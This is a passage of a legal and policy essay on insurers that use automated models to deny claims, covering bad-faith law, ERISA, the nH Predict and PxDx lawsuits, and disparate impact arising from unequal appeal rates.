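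It follows that a deployer acts wrongly if it keeps both the model and the proceeds, and points to the appeal.

An insurance policy promises to pay for covered treatment, just as a benefits law entitles people to benefits. The usual objection to the first premise is that no insurer can promise perfect decisions, so perhaps it owes people only a reasonable process. But since the policy promises payment, the fact that every system errs excuses an insurer for making a mistake, not for keeping the money once the mistake is known.

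A deployer can object to the second that its model makes fewer mistakes than the staff it replaced, and that the money for re-checking old decisions would be better spent elsewhere. Both could be true. A model that cuts the error rate from 50% to 40% is an improvement, and switching it off would be a mistake. That supports using the model but doesn't settle what to do about the 40%, especially if the model is also cheaper and the savings would pay for the checks.

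The third premise is the most disputed. Adults are generally responsible for asserting their own rights, and courts enforce deadlines even against people with good cases. The Sixth Circuit used related reasoning in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.* (2023), a case about MiDAS. It granted two supervisors immunity from the last four plaintiffs' claims, partly because each plaintiff had received notices and a chance to appeal before the state took any money. The court held only that no clearly established law made the notices inadequate, and did not decide whether they were adequate.

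A missed deadline may be a good reason for a court to stop hearing a case, since courts and defendants need disputes to end. It is a weaker reason for a deployer to reject an appeal when it already knows it was wrong. Appeals also can't replace evidence that the model is reliable. Huang and Grote argue that experts have to produce that evidence, because ordinary people lack the skills, and that the public is entitled to assurance that it exists.

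The premise fails in some cases. If a shop overcharges customers by 50 cents, tells them so and offers a one-click refund, those who ignore the message have probably decided that the refund isn't worth their time. Both they and the shop knew of the error. But Michigan's claimants and most patients with a refused claim know far less than the deployer about the chance that the decision was wrong.

### Two insurers with the same error rate

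Suppose two insurers each refuse 1,000 claims a year, 400 of them wrongly. Few patients appeal, but nearly all appeals succeed. The first insurer audits a sample in January and learns its error rate, while the second never checks.

If the first insurer reviews the rest of its refusals and pays everyone by March, it will have treated its patients much better than the second has. But in a lawsuit over last year's refusals, the first insurer's audit would be the best evidence against it, while the second could truthfully say that it did not know about its errors. If a court punished the first more heavily, it would give both insurers a reason not to check for errors.

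If the first insurer does nothing about the audit, it deserves more blame than the second for every later wrong refusal. Both still owe $10,000 to each of 400 patients, because what an insurer knew affects how severely it should be punished but not how much it owes.

The second insurer also cannot claim innocence indefinitely. Each appeal it loses gives it more reason to check for errors, and a sample would cost it $30,000. Suppose one of its managers proposes the sample, and her boss, expecting it to reveal hundreds of errors, cancels it so that there will be no record of them. The insurer has then moved from negligence to wilful blindness, and it is hard to see why it should be treated any better than one that read the audit and kept the money.

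## Bad faith and the lawsuits over automated insurance denials

An insurer that keeps money it owes a patient has broken its contract with her. In many US states it may also have committed the tort of bad faith, a civil wrong for which a court can award more than the contract promised. An insurer commits this tort if it refuses a benefit without a good reason and either knows it has none or doesn't care. That comes close to describing an insurer that profits from known errors, but none of the three best-known lawsuits over automated health insurance denials still includes a claim for this tort.

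### Two duties of good faith

Courts read a promise of good faith into every contract, called the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. *Memorandum Opinion & Order* (2025), a ruling by the US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky in a suit against the insurer Humana, describes a breach as conduct that "denied the benefit of the bargain originally intended by the parties". Someone who breaks this promise usually owes contract damages, meaning the sum promised plus any losses that both sides could have foreseen.

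Contract damages do little to deter insurers from denying valid claims, because an insurer that loses in court pays roughly what it already owed. So from the 1970s, courts in California and then many other states let policyholders sue in tort as well. A tort award can cover distress and resulting financial losses, such as the loss from having to sell a home, and sometimes includes punitive damages. The courts reasoned that people buy insurance for security, and that a sick person whose insurer refuses to pay can't buy another policy to cover that illness.

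The Wisconsin Supreme Court set out the usual test in *Anderson v. Continental Insurance Co.* (1978). The policyholder must show that:

1. the insurer had no reasonable basis for refusing the benefit, and
2. the insurer knew this or recklessly disregarded it.

An honest mistake therefore isn't bad faith. An insurer may also dispute a claim that is "fairly debatable", on the facts or the law. If two competent doctors disagree about whether a patient needs surgery, her insurer can side with the more sceptical one, even if a jury later decides that the policy covered the surgery. Alabama goes further by requiring, in an ordinary bad-faith case, that the policyholder's contract claim be so strong that no reasonable jury could reject it.

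Without some defence of this kind, every insurer that lost a coverage dispute would risk tort damages. Insurers would pay doubtful claims to avoid that risk, and other customers would bear the cost. But the defence also helps an insurer whose refusals are often wrong, because its lawyers can usually find something to debate in a medical file.

The invented insurer could argue, more boldly, that each refusal was a reasonable bet because its audit found that 60% of its refusals were right. That argument should fail, because a reasonable basis has to come from the patient's own policy and records. The court in *Anderson* allowed a jury to infer knowledge from reckless indifference to the facts or to the proof a policyholder had sent in. An insurer fits that description if it refuses a claim without opening the file, knowing that two in five such refusals are wrong.

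### Zilisch and proof by pattern

The Arizona Supreme Court considered the defence in *Zilisch v. State Farm* (2000). Kimberly Zilisch suffered serious injuries in a car crash, and the other drivers' insurance did not cover all her losses. Her own State Farm policy covered such shortfalls up to $100,000. State Farm offered her less, then paid the full amount after arbitrators valued her injuries well above the limit.

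Zilisch sued over how the company had treated her in the meantime, and a jury found bad faith. An appeals court overturned the verdict because the value of her claim had been fairly debatable. The Arizona Supreme Court disagreed, holding that a fairly debatable position is necessary for an insurer to escape liability but not always sufficient. A jury may also consider whether the insurer investigated, evaluated and processed the claim reasonably and, if it didn't, whether it knew that.

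Some of Zilisch's evidence indicated that State Farm had set arbitrary targets for reducing what it paid on claims, and that its claims staff earned more or less depending on how much they paid out. The jury could use this to judge whether her treatment was an accident or company policy.

This kind of proof suits automated decisions because one patient's file rarely shows what managers knew about a model, but the managers' targets, bonuses and audits may. However, a company can have good reasons to spend less on claims, since insurers do overpay some of them. A target is stronger evidence against the company if staff could only have met it by refusing valid claims. The patient also has to sue, and to connect the wider pattern to her own refusal.

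### Unum and the value of ERISA

The scandal at the disability insurer Provident, which merged with Unum in 1999, shows how such a pattern can look from inside a company and how an insurer can escape the tort of bad faith. John Langbein, a professor of trust law, describes the scandal in *Trust Law as Regulatory Law* (2007). In the 1990s Provident was losing money on generous policies it had sold to doctors and other professionals, and it reorganised its claims department to close more claims. Former employees described targets for ending claims and pressure to meet them. Langbein concluded that the company had deliberately refused valid claims. In 2004 it agreed with state regulators to pay a $15 million fine and to offer more than 200,000 people a reassessment of claims it had refused or ended.

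A wronged customer's remedies depended on how she had got her policy. Joan Hangarter, a Californian chiropractor, had bought hers herself, so she could sue Provident for bad faith under state law. In 2004 a federal appeals court upheld her award of more than $7 million, most of it punitive damages. If she had got the same cover through a private employer, it would normally have fallen under the Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA), the federal law that governs most benefits private employers provide. The US Supreme Court held in *Pilot Life Insurance Co. v. Dedeaux* (1987) that ERISA overrides state bad-faith claims. Under ERISA, Hangarter could have recovered her unpaid benefits and perhaps interest and legal fees, but not punitive damages or damages for distress.

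Provident's managers understood the difference. An internal memo from October 1995, which Langbein quotes, described a task force that would identify policies covered by ERISA and try to bring more under it. "The advantages of ERISA coverage in litigious situations are enormous," the memo read. Provident had settled 12 disputes for $7.8 million in total, which by the memo's estimate would have cost between nothing and $0.5 million under ERISA.

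The memo shows Provident managers working out how much less a lost dispute would cost the company under ERISA. It does not establish that the 12 customers were entitled to their benefits, or that anyone at Provident refused a claim because ERISA covered it. For the invented insurer, ERISA would remove most of what it could lose beyond the benefit itself, so refusing valid claims would save it money even if many patients sued.

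The limits on remedies have a serious justification. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Pilot Life* that Congress had balanced prompt and fair handling of claims against the need to encourage employers to offer benefits. Employers do not have to provide disability or health cover, and some might stop if the cost of jury verdicts pushed up premiums.

Many benefit plans give the insurer discretion to interpret them, and judges then overturn a refusal only if the insurer abused that discretion. Langbein argued that judges should not defer in this way to an insurer that pays the claims it decides, a narrower change than restoring the tort. In *Metropolitan Life Insurance Co. v. Glenn* (2008), the Supreme Court kept the deference but told judges to take the conflict of interest into account. The Court, citing Langbein's account of Unum, said the conflict should count for more if the insurer has a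 history of biased decisions, and for less if it has worked to make its decisions accurate, for example by penalising staff for errors whichever side they favour. An insurer that audits its refusals and corrects the errors would therefore be in a stronger position in court.

### nH Predict and the 1% target

The Medicare Advantage lawsuits raise a similar conflict between state claims and federal law. In *Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, the plaintiffs say that nH Predict's forecasts of how long patients would need care replaced doctors' judgement. The 90% and 0.2% figures from that case come from sources other than an audit of the model.

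According to the *First Amended Class Action Complaint*, UnitedHealth bought the tool's developer, naviHealth, for $2.5 billion in 2020 and set staff a target of keeping nursing-facility stays within 1% of the forecast. The plaintiffs cite the health news outlet STAT for the target. They also allege that naviHealth disciplined and dismissed employees who departed from the forecasts, and that staff refused to show patients their reports because the information was proprietary.

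If the target applied to each patient, a forecast of 20 days would leave staff about five hours of leeway, making it nearly impossible to respond to a slow recovery. If the target applied to an average across many patients, a care coordinator could let one person stay longer and still meet it, as long as others left early. Either version would resemble the targets in *Zilisch*, because it would give staff a reason to follow the forecast that was unrelated to the individual patient.

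UnitedHealth disputes the central allegation. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (February 2025) records that the company denied using nH Predict at all. In a later dispute over documents, which the court decided in March 2026, UnitedHealth argued that it had not used nH Predict before July 2019 and that the plaintiffs were wrong to assume the tool makes coverage decisions. The two sides could agree that staff saw the forecasts and still disagree about whether a doctor made the decision. The court left that question for later, so no judge has found that nH Predict refused anyone care.

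### Why the court excused unfinished appeals

UnitedHealth asked Judge John Tunheim to dismiss the case, partly because no plaintiff had completed Medicare's appeals. People who challenge a Medicare benefit decision must normally finish those appeals before they can sue. This requirement, known as exhaustion, lets the agency correct its own mistakes and spares the courts many cases. The plaintiffs said they were challenging the process, not the refusals. Tunheim replied that their complaint was ultimately about a denial of benefits, so the requirement applied.

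Tunheim then excused the plaintiffs from this requirement. A court cannot waive the part that requires a patient to have submitted a claim, but all of the plaintiffs had done so. It may waive the rest after considering whether the lawsuit is separate from the claim for benefits, whether waiting would cause irreparable harm, and whether further appeals would be futile. Tunheim found that the lawsuit was not separate, but that the other two considerations justified a waiver. Some patients had allegedly gone without care and got worse or died, and later payment could not undo that harm.

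Further appeals appeared futile because UnitedHealth allegedly issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, which forced her to start again. The company also allegedly paid when a case neared the end of the process, which kept it from reaching a court. Tunheim made no finding that UnitedHealth had done either, because he was deciding a motion to dismiss, when a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true.

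The plaintiffs in the lawsuit against Humana say the company used the same tool. One of them, Sharon Merkley, allegedly received seven refusals for the same care within 30 days, each after she had won an appeal. After another hospital stay a month later, she allegedly received five more.

Insurers have a reasonable reply to each allegation. Appeals exist so that patients can get refusals reversed. A patient's condition also changes during a stay, so a new refusal may rest on new facts, though Merkley's lawyers say hers did not. But if a court required patients in such cases to exhaust every appeal before suing, an insurer could avoid judicial review of its method indefinitely by paying the few who persisted, while still using the method on everyone else.

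### Which claims the Medicare Act displaced

The plaintiffs' state-law claims could still fail if federal law pre-empted them. The Medicare Act provides that federal standards for Medicare Advantage "shall supersede any State law or regulation", except laws on licensing and insurers' solvency. Until 2003, the Act displaced only state laws inconsistent with the federal standards. Tunheim applied a broader test from the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court above his. Under that test, a state-law claim fails if it regulates the same subject as a Medicare standard or frustrates the purpose of one.

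The bad-faith claim failed this test. A court would have to decide whether UnitedHealth's refusals, and its use of nH Predict to make them, were reasonable, but federal rules already govern what Medicare Advantage plans must cover and how they must decide. Tunheim dismissed the claim for the same reason as the claims under state insurance and competition statutes. He also dismissed a claim for unjust enrichment, which would require a defendant to return a benefit it wrongly kept, because he would have had to work out which treatments UnitedHealth should have paid for.

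Two claims survived, one for breach of contract and one for breach of the implied covenant of good faith and fair dealing. UnitedHealth's plan documents told members that its "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about the care they receive. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota said a judge can compare that statement with the company's conduct without applying any Medicare standard. Judge Tunheim later confirmed that the contract claims cover only breaches of terms in those documents.

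This distinction is open to challenge. Federal rules also govern who decides, since a health professional must review any refusal on grounds of medical necessity. A contract claim about who decided therefore seems to concern a subject that Medicare regulates too, and Humana made a similar argument in its own case. The best answer is that a company takes on the duty itself when it makes a promise to its customers, whereas bad-faith law would impose a state's standard of reasonableness on it. That is a plausible reading of a law aimed at state regulation, but a higher court could read it differently.

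### What UnitedHealth has to disclose

Since the contract claims survived, the plaintiffs can demand evidence about how UnitedHealth used the tool. The company wanted to begin with only the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the court refused. The US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), which Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins issued in March, then settled most of the remaining arguments:

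| UnitedHealth must hand over | UnitedHealth may withhold |
|---|---|
| Documents that analyse nH Predict or explain how it works and why naviHealth built it | The tool's data, rules, source code and underlying medical guidelines |
| Projected savings on care after hospital stays from buying naviHealth | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Material from government investigations of AI tools used in decisions about this care | Internal investigations of its other algorithms |
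| Evaluation, pay and discipline records for care coordinators and medical directors who make recommendations about this care | Disciplinary records for all other naviHealth staff |
| Records of how its AI Review Board oversaw nH Predict | Documents about whether it follows general medical standards |

If UnitedHealth has ever measured nH Predict's errors, the study would probably fall under the first item. The plaintiffs could learn the error rate, or at least what managers believed it to be, even though neither of their remaining claims depends on it. Evidence of projected savings and staff discipline would also matter in a bad-faith case, but here the plaintiffs can use it only to show that the company let the tool make coverage decisions.

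Elkins allowed requests going back to 2017 so that the plaintiffs can compare the company's practices before and after it adopted the tool. She cited a 2024 Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's refusal rate for this type of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase makes it harder to argue that the tool changed nothing, but it doesn't establish a higher error rate, because the company might previously have approved too much.

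In May 2026, Elkins scheduled the case to be ready for trial around December 6, 2027 (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). That date may slip because on September 1 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed UnitedHealth to add a new defence and told the parties to propose changes to the other deadlines (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

The new defence is the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops customers from suing to recover part of a price that a company has filed with its regulator. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) claims that members overpaid for their insurance because they did not get the review process they had paid for. Medicare Advantage insurers submit pricing bids to CMS, so UnitedHealth can argue that a court may not second-guess those prices. The plaintiffs objected that the company had known about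 this overpayment theory for years, and that they would have investigated what it told regulators if it had raised the defence earlier.

### The Humana ruling

The Kentucky court decided Humana's motion to dismiss in August 2025, six months after the Minnesota ruling. By then the plaintiffs in *Barrows v. Humana* had conceded that the Medicare Act pre-empts their bad-faith claim and two of their claims under state insurance rules. The court followed Tunheim and let the claims for breach of contract and breach of the implied covenant proceed. Humana had argued that its plan document was not a contract, but Humana describes it in the text as "part of our contract with you".

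The two courts disagreed about what the plaintiffs were challenging. Tunheim treated all the claims before him as disputes about benefits. The US District Court for the Western District of Kentucky held that most of the claims against Humana concerned the process the company had promised and the premiums people had paid for it. The proposed class for the contract claims includes everyone who bought one of Humana's Medicare Advantage plans, whether or not they ever made an insurance claim. The court therefore held that most of the claims needed no Medicare appeal, and it waived the requirement for any that did.

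The courts also reached opposite results on unjust enrichment. The two insurers' conduct was similar, but the lawyers described the loss differently, which largely explains the split. UnitedHealth's customers asked for medical payments the company had allegedly kept, and the Medicare Act pre-empted that claim because a judge would have had to decide what Medicare covers. Humana's customers asked for premiums they had paid for a service they allegedly did not receive, and the Kentucky court let their claim go ahead. The Kentucky court also wrote that the Act pre-empts the claim, but that appears to be a slip, because it contradicts the final order and the court's own explanation one page earlier.

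Of the surviving claims, this one comes closest to covering what makes uncontested errors objectionable, which is that the deployer knows about them and profits from them. The court said it would ask whether Humana "knowingly violated its contract with insureds and kept the proceeds", and Kentucky law requires bad faith for this kind of claim. But the plaintiffs have to show that Humana knew it was breaking its promise about who would review insurance claims, and showing that it knew many of its refusals were wrong would not be enough.

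A fraud claim also survived. The plaintiffs say that Humana did not tell customers an algorithm would make coverage decisions, and that they would have paid less or chosen another insurer if they had known. The *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives Humana until January 13, 2027 to oppose class certification, when a judge decides whether the plaintiffs may sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. The parties will propose the rest of the schedule, including the likely length of a trial, after that ruling.

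### PxDx and the button

The lawsuit against Cigna concerns a simpler tool, PxDx, and a different federal law. PxDx checks whether the diagnosis on a bill is one that Cigna accepts for the treatment the patient received. If it isn't, a Cigna doctor can refuse the claim along with many others at once. The news organisation ProPublica reported in *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours in total, compared with 25,000 hours if they had spent five minutes on each claim.

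ProPublica also reported Cigna's estimate that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. The system mostly reviewed claims for fairly cheap tests and treatments. Suppose the invented insurer wrongly refuses a $300 test, 5% of patients appeal, nine in ten of them win, and each appeal costs $500 to handle. The insurer then spends an average of $38.50 per refusal on handling appeals and paying for tests after successful ones, so it saves $261.50 compared with approving the test at the start.

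The 5% estimate of appeals does not prove that Cigna planned to exploit people's failure to appeal, since any insurer needs such an estimate to staff its appeals department. The report contains no error rate for PxDx, and many bills with the wrong diagnosis code may deserve refusal. Cigna has said that the system speeds up payment for routine care and does not prevent treatment, because the review happens afterwards. Law360's *Snyder et al v. Cigna Group et al* (2023), which tracks a second lawsuit over PxDx, notes that Cigna called the article behind that suit "misleading" and said that the plaintiffs misunderstood its process. But the estimate would show that Cigna expected almost all PxDx refusals to stand, whether they were right or wrong.

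The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* had health plans under ERISA and did not sue for bad faith. Judge Dale Drozd ruled on their case in March 2025, in the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). He first had to establish whose claims PxDx had refused. A Cigna medical officer stated that the system had not handled the claims of three of the six plaintiffs, including Suzanne Kisting-Leung. These three had no evidence to the contrary, so they could not challenge the use of PxDx.

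Drozd dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to try again. They had argued that Cigna's reasons for refusing them were wrong, but had not identified terms in their plans that entitled them to payment. One plaintiff, Randall Rentsch, had also sued for his benefits too late. He said he learned about PxDx from ProPublica's 2023 article, but an earlier refusal letter had mentioned it. His case shows that naming a piece of software in a notice may do little to inform recipients who have no reason to recognise the name.

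The claim about Cigna's process did better. Under ERISA, a company that administers a plan is a fiduciary, so it must follow the plan's terms and act in the members' interest. The plaintiffs' plans allegedly promised that a medical director would decide whether care was medically necessary. Cigna replied that its doctors did decide, because they used PxDx. Drozd rejected the reading that an algorithm could make the decision "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He wrote that even if he had to defer to Cigna's interpretation, this one conflicted with the plain words of the plan.

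A claim under California's unfair competition law also survived for Samantha Dababneh and another plaintiff whose insurance claim Cigna had allegedly put through PxDx. It relies on a state rule that only a licensed health professional may refuse care as medically unnecessary. ERISA normally overrides state laws that relate to employee benefits, except those that regulate insurance. Drozd held that the exception applied because the rule limits what insurers and customers can agree to. Under the rule, an insurer can't offer a cheaper policy in which software makes these decisions.

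The US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that the plaintiffs could at least seek an injunction requiring Cigna to change how it handles claims. An injunction would apply to future refusals even if no one appealed them, but it would not by itself repay anyone whose claim Cigna had already refused.

By August 2026 only Dababneh and Rentsch remained as named plaintiffs, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents. The two sides asked for a schedule that would end their arguments over class certification in March 2027. An earlier order set the trial for November 30, 2027.

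### Who decided, and how often they were wrong

None of the three cases has reached trial. If the plaintiffs win, it will mainly be because software made decisions that the insurers had said people would make. Suppose one insurer promises that doctors will decide claims but lets a model do it, and 5% of the model's refusals are wrong. A competitor makes the same promise and keeps it. Its doctors read every file, but 40% of their refusals are wrong, and its managers know this. Only the first insurer has broken its promise, although each patient the second wrongly refused could still try to recover her own benefits.

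The doctors' conduct would matter more under bad-faith law. The test is whether the insurer had a reasonable basis for refusing a claim and whether it knew that it didn't. The same test applies to decisions made by people and by software. Federal law blocks its use in Medicare Advantage and in most private employers' plans. It still applies to much of the insurance people buy for themselves, such as car and home insurance and, in many states, individual health plans. Kalda and colleagues' evidence on rejected hurricane claims comes from one of these markets.

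Asking who decided a claim has practical advantages. A court can find out from staff instructions and computer logs, whereas it would need an expert audit to learn the error rate. A doctor who reads the file will also catch some mistakes. A customer who paid for a doctor's judgement and didn't get it has lost something even if the model was right about her.

The error rate can still be evidence in these cases. The plaintiffs in *Lokken* argue that so many reversals on appeal suggest a lack of human review. This inference is weak on its own, because doctors can also make many mistakes, but it becomes stronger if logs show that doctors approved the model's output within seconds.

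But an insurer could avoid future contract claims of this kind without correcting any errors. It could rewrite its plan documents to say that software helps make coverage decisions, or have doctors spend longer on each file while still following the model. California's rule blocks the first option because an insurer cannot contract out of it. Neither the rule nor the contract claims would cover a doctor who reads the file carefully but makes the wrong decision.

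The damages are also poorly suited to uncontested errors. If the hypothetical insurer has 20,000 members and a court decides that the missing doctors' reviews made each membership worth $60 less per year, the insurer would owe $1.2 million a year. It saves $3.62 million on wrong refusals when one in ten wronged patients appeals, so it would still be $2.42 million ahead. A patient who lost $10,000 would get $60, the same as a member who never saw a doctor. Even that $60 could be hard to prove, because many Medicare Advantage members pay no premium beyond the standard Medicare one.

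The UnitedHealth plaintiffs ask, as an alternative, for compensation for the harm the breach caused. That could come much closer to covering what wrongly refused patients lost. But each patient might then have to show that a doctor would have approved her care, and a judge may be reluctant to decide thousands of such questions in one class action.

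## Disparate impact when some groups contest less than others

Under the branch of US discrimination law called disparate impact, an insurer can be liable if its methods harm a protected group, such as Black customers, more than others and lack a sufficient justification. A customer who sues on this basis may not have to show what the insurer promised or knew, as she would in a suit for breach of contract or bad faith.

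The disparate impact doctrine comes from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). De Kervor and Levine, two lawyers who defend the doctrine, describe the case in a commentary on recent attempts to end it. Duke Power required a high-school diploma and aptitude tests for its better-paid jobs. These requirements excluded Black workers disproportionately, though nobody proved that the company had chosen them for that reason. The US Supreme Court held that the requirements could still be illegal.

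Intentional discrimination, or disparate treatment, is harder to prove than disparate impact. The Supreme Court held in *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) that a decision-maker discriminates intentionally only if it acts "because of" the harm to a group, not "in spite of" it. If an insurer knows that its model's errors hurt Black patients more but keeps the model because it is cheap, it acts in spite of the harm, so a claim of intentional discrimination would probably fail.

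A disparate impact claim has three steps. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) set them out for housing in a 2013 rule, described in Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Rescind Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Regulations* (2026):

1. The plaintiff shows that a particular practice causes a disparity, or predictably will.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a substantial and legitimate interest.
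3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that a less discriminatory practice would serve the same interest.

In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court accepted disparate impact claims about housing by five votes to four. The Court also called for safeguards to protect defendants, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court rules in favor of HUD in disparate impact rule case* (2023). A statistical gap alone is not enough, so a plaintiff must identify a policy that causes it. The plaintiff in *Inclusive Communities* won in the Supreme Court, but a federal court in Texas then dismissed the suit after years of litigation (Inside Mortgage Finance's *U.S. Court Applies Landmark SCOTUS Decision in Latest Ruling*).

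### How a fair model can produce an unfair result

Suppose the invented insurer refuses 500 claims from each of two groups of patients, and 200 refusals in each group are wrong. A bias test of the model would show equal error rates. But 30% of the wrongly refused patients in group A contest the refusal, compared with 5% in group B, and 90% of these contests succeed.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
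| Wrong refusals | 200 | 200 |
| Contested | 60 | 10 |
| Reversed | 54 | 9 |
| Uncorrected errors | 146 | 191 |

Group B ends up with 31% more uncorrected errors. If each claim is worth $10,000, its members together lose $450,000 more than group A's. Patients can therefore end up with unequal treatment even when error rates at the first decision are equal.

With *W* wrong refusals in each group, an overturn rate of *w* and contest rates of *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ, the difference in uncorrected errors is:

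*W* · *w* · (*c*ₐ − *c*ᵦ)

Suppose an insurer makes 200 errors against each of two groups, and one group contests 30% of them while the other contests 5%. If 90% of contests succeed, the groups are left with 146 and 191 uncorrected errors, a difference of 45. If only half succeeded, they would have 170 and 195, a difference of 25. If the insurer rejected every appeal, there would be no difference. Closing the gap is therefore a bad goal on its own, since the insurer could reach it by treating everyone worse.

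The size of the disparity also depends on what one counts. Under a long-standing rule of thumb in US employment guidelines, a selection rate below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate is evidence of disparate impact. The insurer reverses 27% of group A's wrong refusals and 4.5% of group B's. Group B's rate is one-sixth of group A's, so the insurer falls far short of the four-fifths threshold. But if each group had made 1,000 valid claims, the insurer would have paid 854 in group A and 809 in group B. Group B's payment rate would be 95% of group A's, so the insurer would pass. If the plaintiff is challenging how the insurer corrects errors, the reversal rates are the better measure, because only wrongly refused patients need a correction.

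The insurer could try to equalise the results in advance by cutting group B's wrong refusals from 200 to 153. If the groups were racial, using a more lenient threshold for group B would mean treating patients differently by race, which is usually illegal in itself. The insurer could avoid that problem by changing how it finds and corrects errors instead.

### Evidence that some groups contest less

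The best evidence concerns property tax. US local governments estimate what each home is worth, usually with an automated model in larger places, and tax the owner in proportion to the estimate. *The Assessment Gap* (Avenancio-León and Howard, 2022) found that Black and Hispanic owners pay 10% to 13% more tax, relative to the market value of their homes, than white owners in the same tax jurisdiction. Officials mostly don't know an owner's race. Just over half of the gap arises between neighbourhoods, because the estimates miss local differences that buyers take into account, and the rest arises between owners in the same neighbourhood.

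An owner can appeal if the estimate seems too high. Avenancio-León and Howard obtained the appeals made to the assessor of Cook County, which includes Chicago, from 2002 to 2015. They compared owners in the same year and the same small area of about 1,200 people:

| Yearly appeals in Cook County | Average | Difference for Black owners |
|---|---|---|
| Owners who appeal | 14.6% | 1.1 points lower |
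| Appeals that succeed | 67.4% | 2.2 points lower |
| Reduction after a successful appeal | 12.0% | 0.48 points smaller |

Each difference is small, and the gap in appeal rates is much narrower than 30% against 5%. But each year of appeals widens the racial gap in assessments by about 0.2%. Over the 14 years that a typical owner keeps a home, that comes to 2.8%, or roughly half of the gap between neighbours. This estimate is rough because it assumes that the yearly differences simply add up.

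Black owners' lower success rate is hard to attribute to weaker cases. The county had overvalued their homes by about 5% relative to their neighbours' homes, so one might expect them to win more often. White owners may have had better paperwork or more help, but the reason isn't clear from the data.

Avenancio-León and Howard also cite a 2013 study by McMillen, who found that appeals made Cook County's assessments more uniform overall but shifted the tax burden towards cheaper homes, in large part because few appeals came from the most over-assessed properties. An appeal system can correct many errors and still do least for the people with the largest ones. Unlike an insurer, a county may gain nothing from an overestimate. Many local governments decide how much to spend and then divide the cost among property owners, so one owner's overpayment lowers everyone else's tax.

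Evidence from health insurance is less direct. *Social Determinants of Health and Insurance Claim Denials for Preventive Care* (Hoagland, Yu and Horný, 2024) covers 1.5 million privately insured patients from 2017 to 2020. It examines care such as cholesterol tests and contraception, which the Affordable Care Act generally requires insurers to cover at no charge. Insurers denied claims 2.11% of the time for households with incomes below $30,000 and 1.02% of the time for those with at least $100,000. Denial rates were 1.13% for white patients, 2.04% for Black patients, 2.44% for Hispanic patients and 2.72% for Asian patients.

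Some of these gaps reflect differences in insurers, places and types of care. After adjustment for these differences, the odds of a refusal were still 43% higher for the poorest group than for the richest. Compared with white patients, the odds were 19% higher for Black patients, 16% higher for Hispanic patients and 54% higher for Asian patients. The differences between the least and most educated patients disappeared after adjustment.

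Hoagland and colleagues measured who received refusals, but not who contested them or how many were wrong. Doctors resubmitted only 32.4% of the refused claims, but the researchers leave the effect of unequal appeals to future research. If poorer patients receive more wrong refusals, they will have more uncorrected errors even if they appeal as often as everyone else, and appealing less often would widen the difference.

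It isn't clear that poorer patients contest less. In Gupta's survey, people on low incomes challenged unexpected bills almost as often as people on high incomes, though the two groups may differ in how well they can do it. *Addressing Financial Barriers to Health Care* describes a programme for insured, low-income New Yorkers between 2014 and 2017, in which advocates resolved 81% of cases where clients had been refused medically necessary care. They corrected billing codes, filed appeals and found administrative mistakes. There were only 22 such cases and no comparison group, so the result shows that expert help can work but not how the clients would have done alone.

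None of these studies compares contest rates by age or disability. Medicare Advantage members, who are older or disabled, appeal more often than HealthCare.gov customers, but the two rates cover different kinds of denials, so the difference is weak evidence about whether age or disability affects how often people appeal.

### Claims handling and tenant scores

Two lawsuits show how courts have applied disparate impact doctrine to automated decisions. In *Huskey v. State Farm Fire and Casualty Company* (2022), two Black homeowners, Jacqueline Huskey and Riian Wynn, allege that their insurer's methods for processing home damage claims flag Black homeowners' claims for extra scrutiny more often than white homeowners' claims. Wynn says her claim took months longer than a neighbour's, required more paperwork and led to a smaller payment. The plaintiffs attribute the disparity to algorithmic tools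 rather than racial hostility.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois (2023) dismissed part of the case and let the rest continue. The surviving claim relies on a single section of the Fair Housing Act, the one covering the terms of a sale or rental and related services (Sampen, 2023, *Claims-handling Discrimination May Trigger FHA Liability*). The case is still open, and the court has not decided whether the allegations are true.

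The alleged harm includes delay and paperwork, which also make an insurance claim harder to pursue. If an insurer's model leads it to request more documents from one group, that group could give up more often, even if the insurer eventually paid every customer who persisted.

Insurers often argue that discrimination law should not interfere with how they assess risk, because a company that misprices risk may go bankrupt. This defence is weaker for claims handling. In a later case, *PCI v. HUD* (2024), the same court observed that claims processing and payment "do not involve actuarial decision-making", citing *Huskey*.

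*Louis v. SafeRent* concerned a company that scored rental applicants. Mary Louis and Monica Douglas, Black women who used government vouchers to pay part of their rent, said landlords had rejected them because of their scores. According to the Department of Justice's *Louis et al. v. SafeRent et al. (D. Mass.)*, they alleged that the scoring algorithm relied on factors that disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants.

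SafeRent replied that landlords made the final decision. The court let the claim proceed because the plaintiffs alleged that landlords had relied solely on the score, according to Cohen Milstein, the plaintiffs' law firm. SafeRent then settled for about $2.3 million and agreed that for five years it would not provide scores for applicants with housing vouchers (Bloomberg Law's *SafeRent’s $2.3 Million Deal in AI Screening Tool Suit Approved* (2024)). The settlement sets no precedent and does not establish that the scores were illegal.

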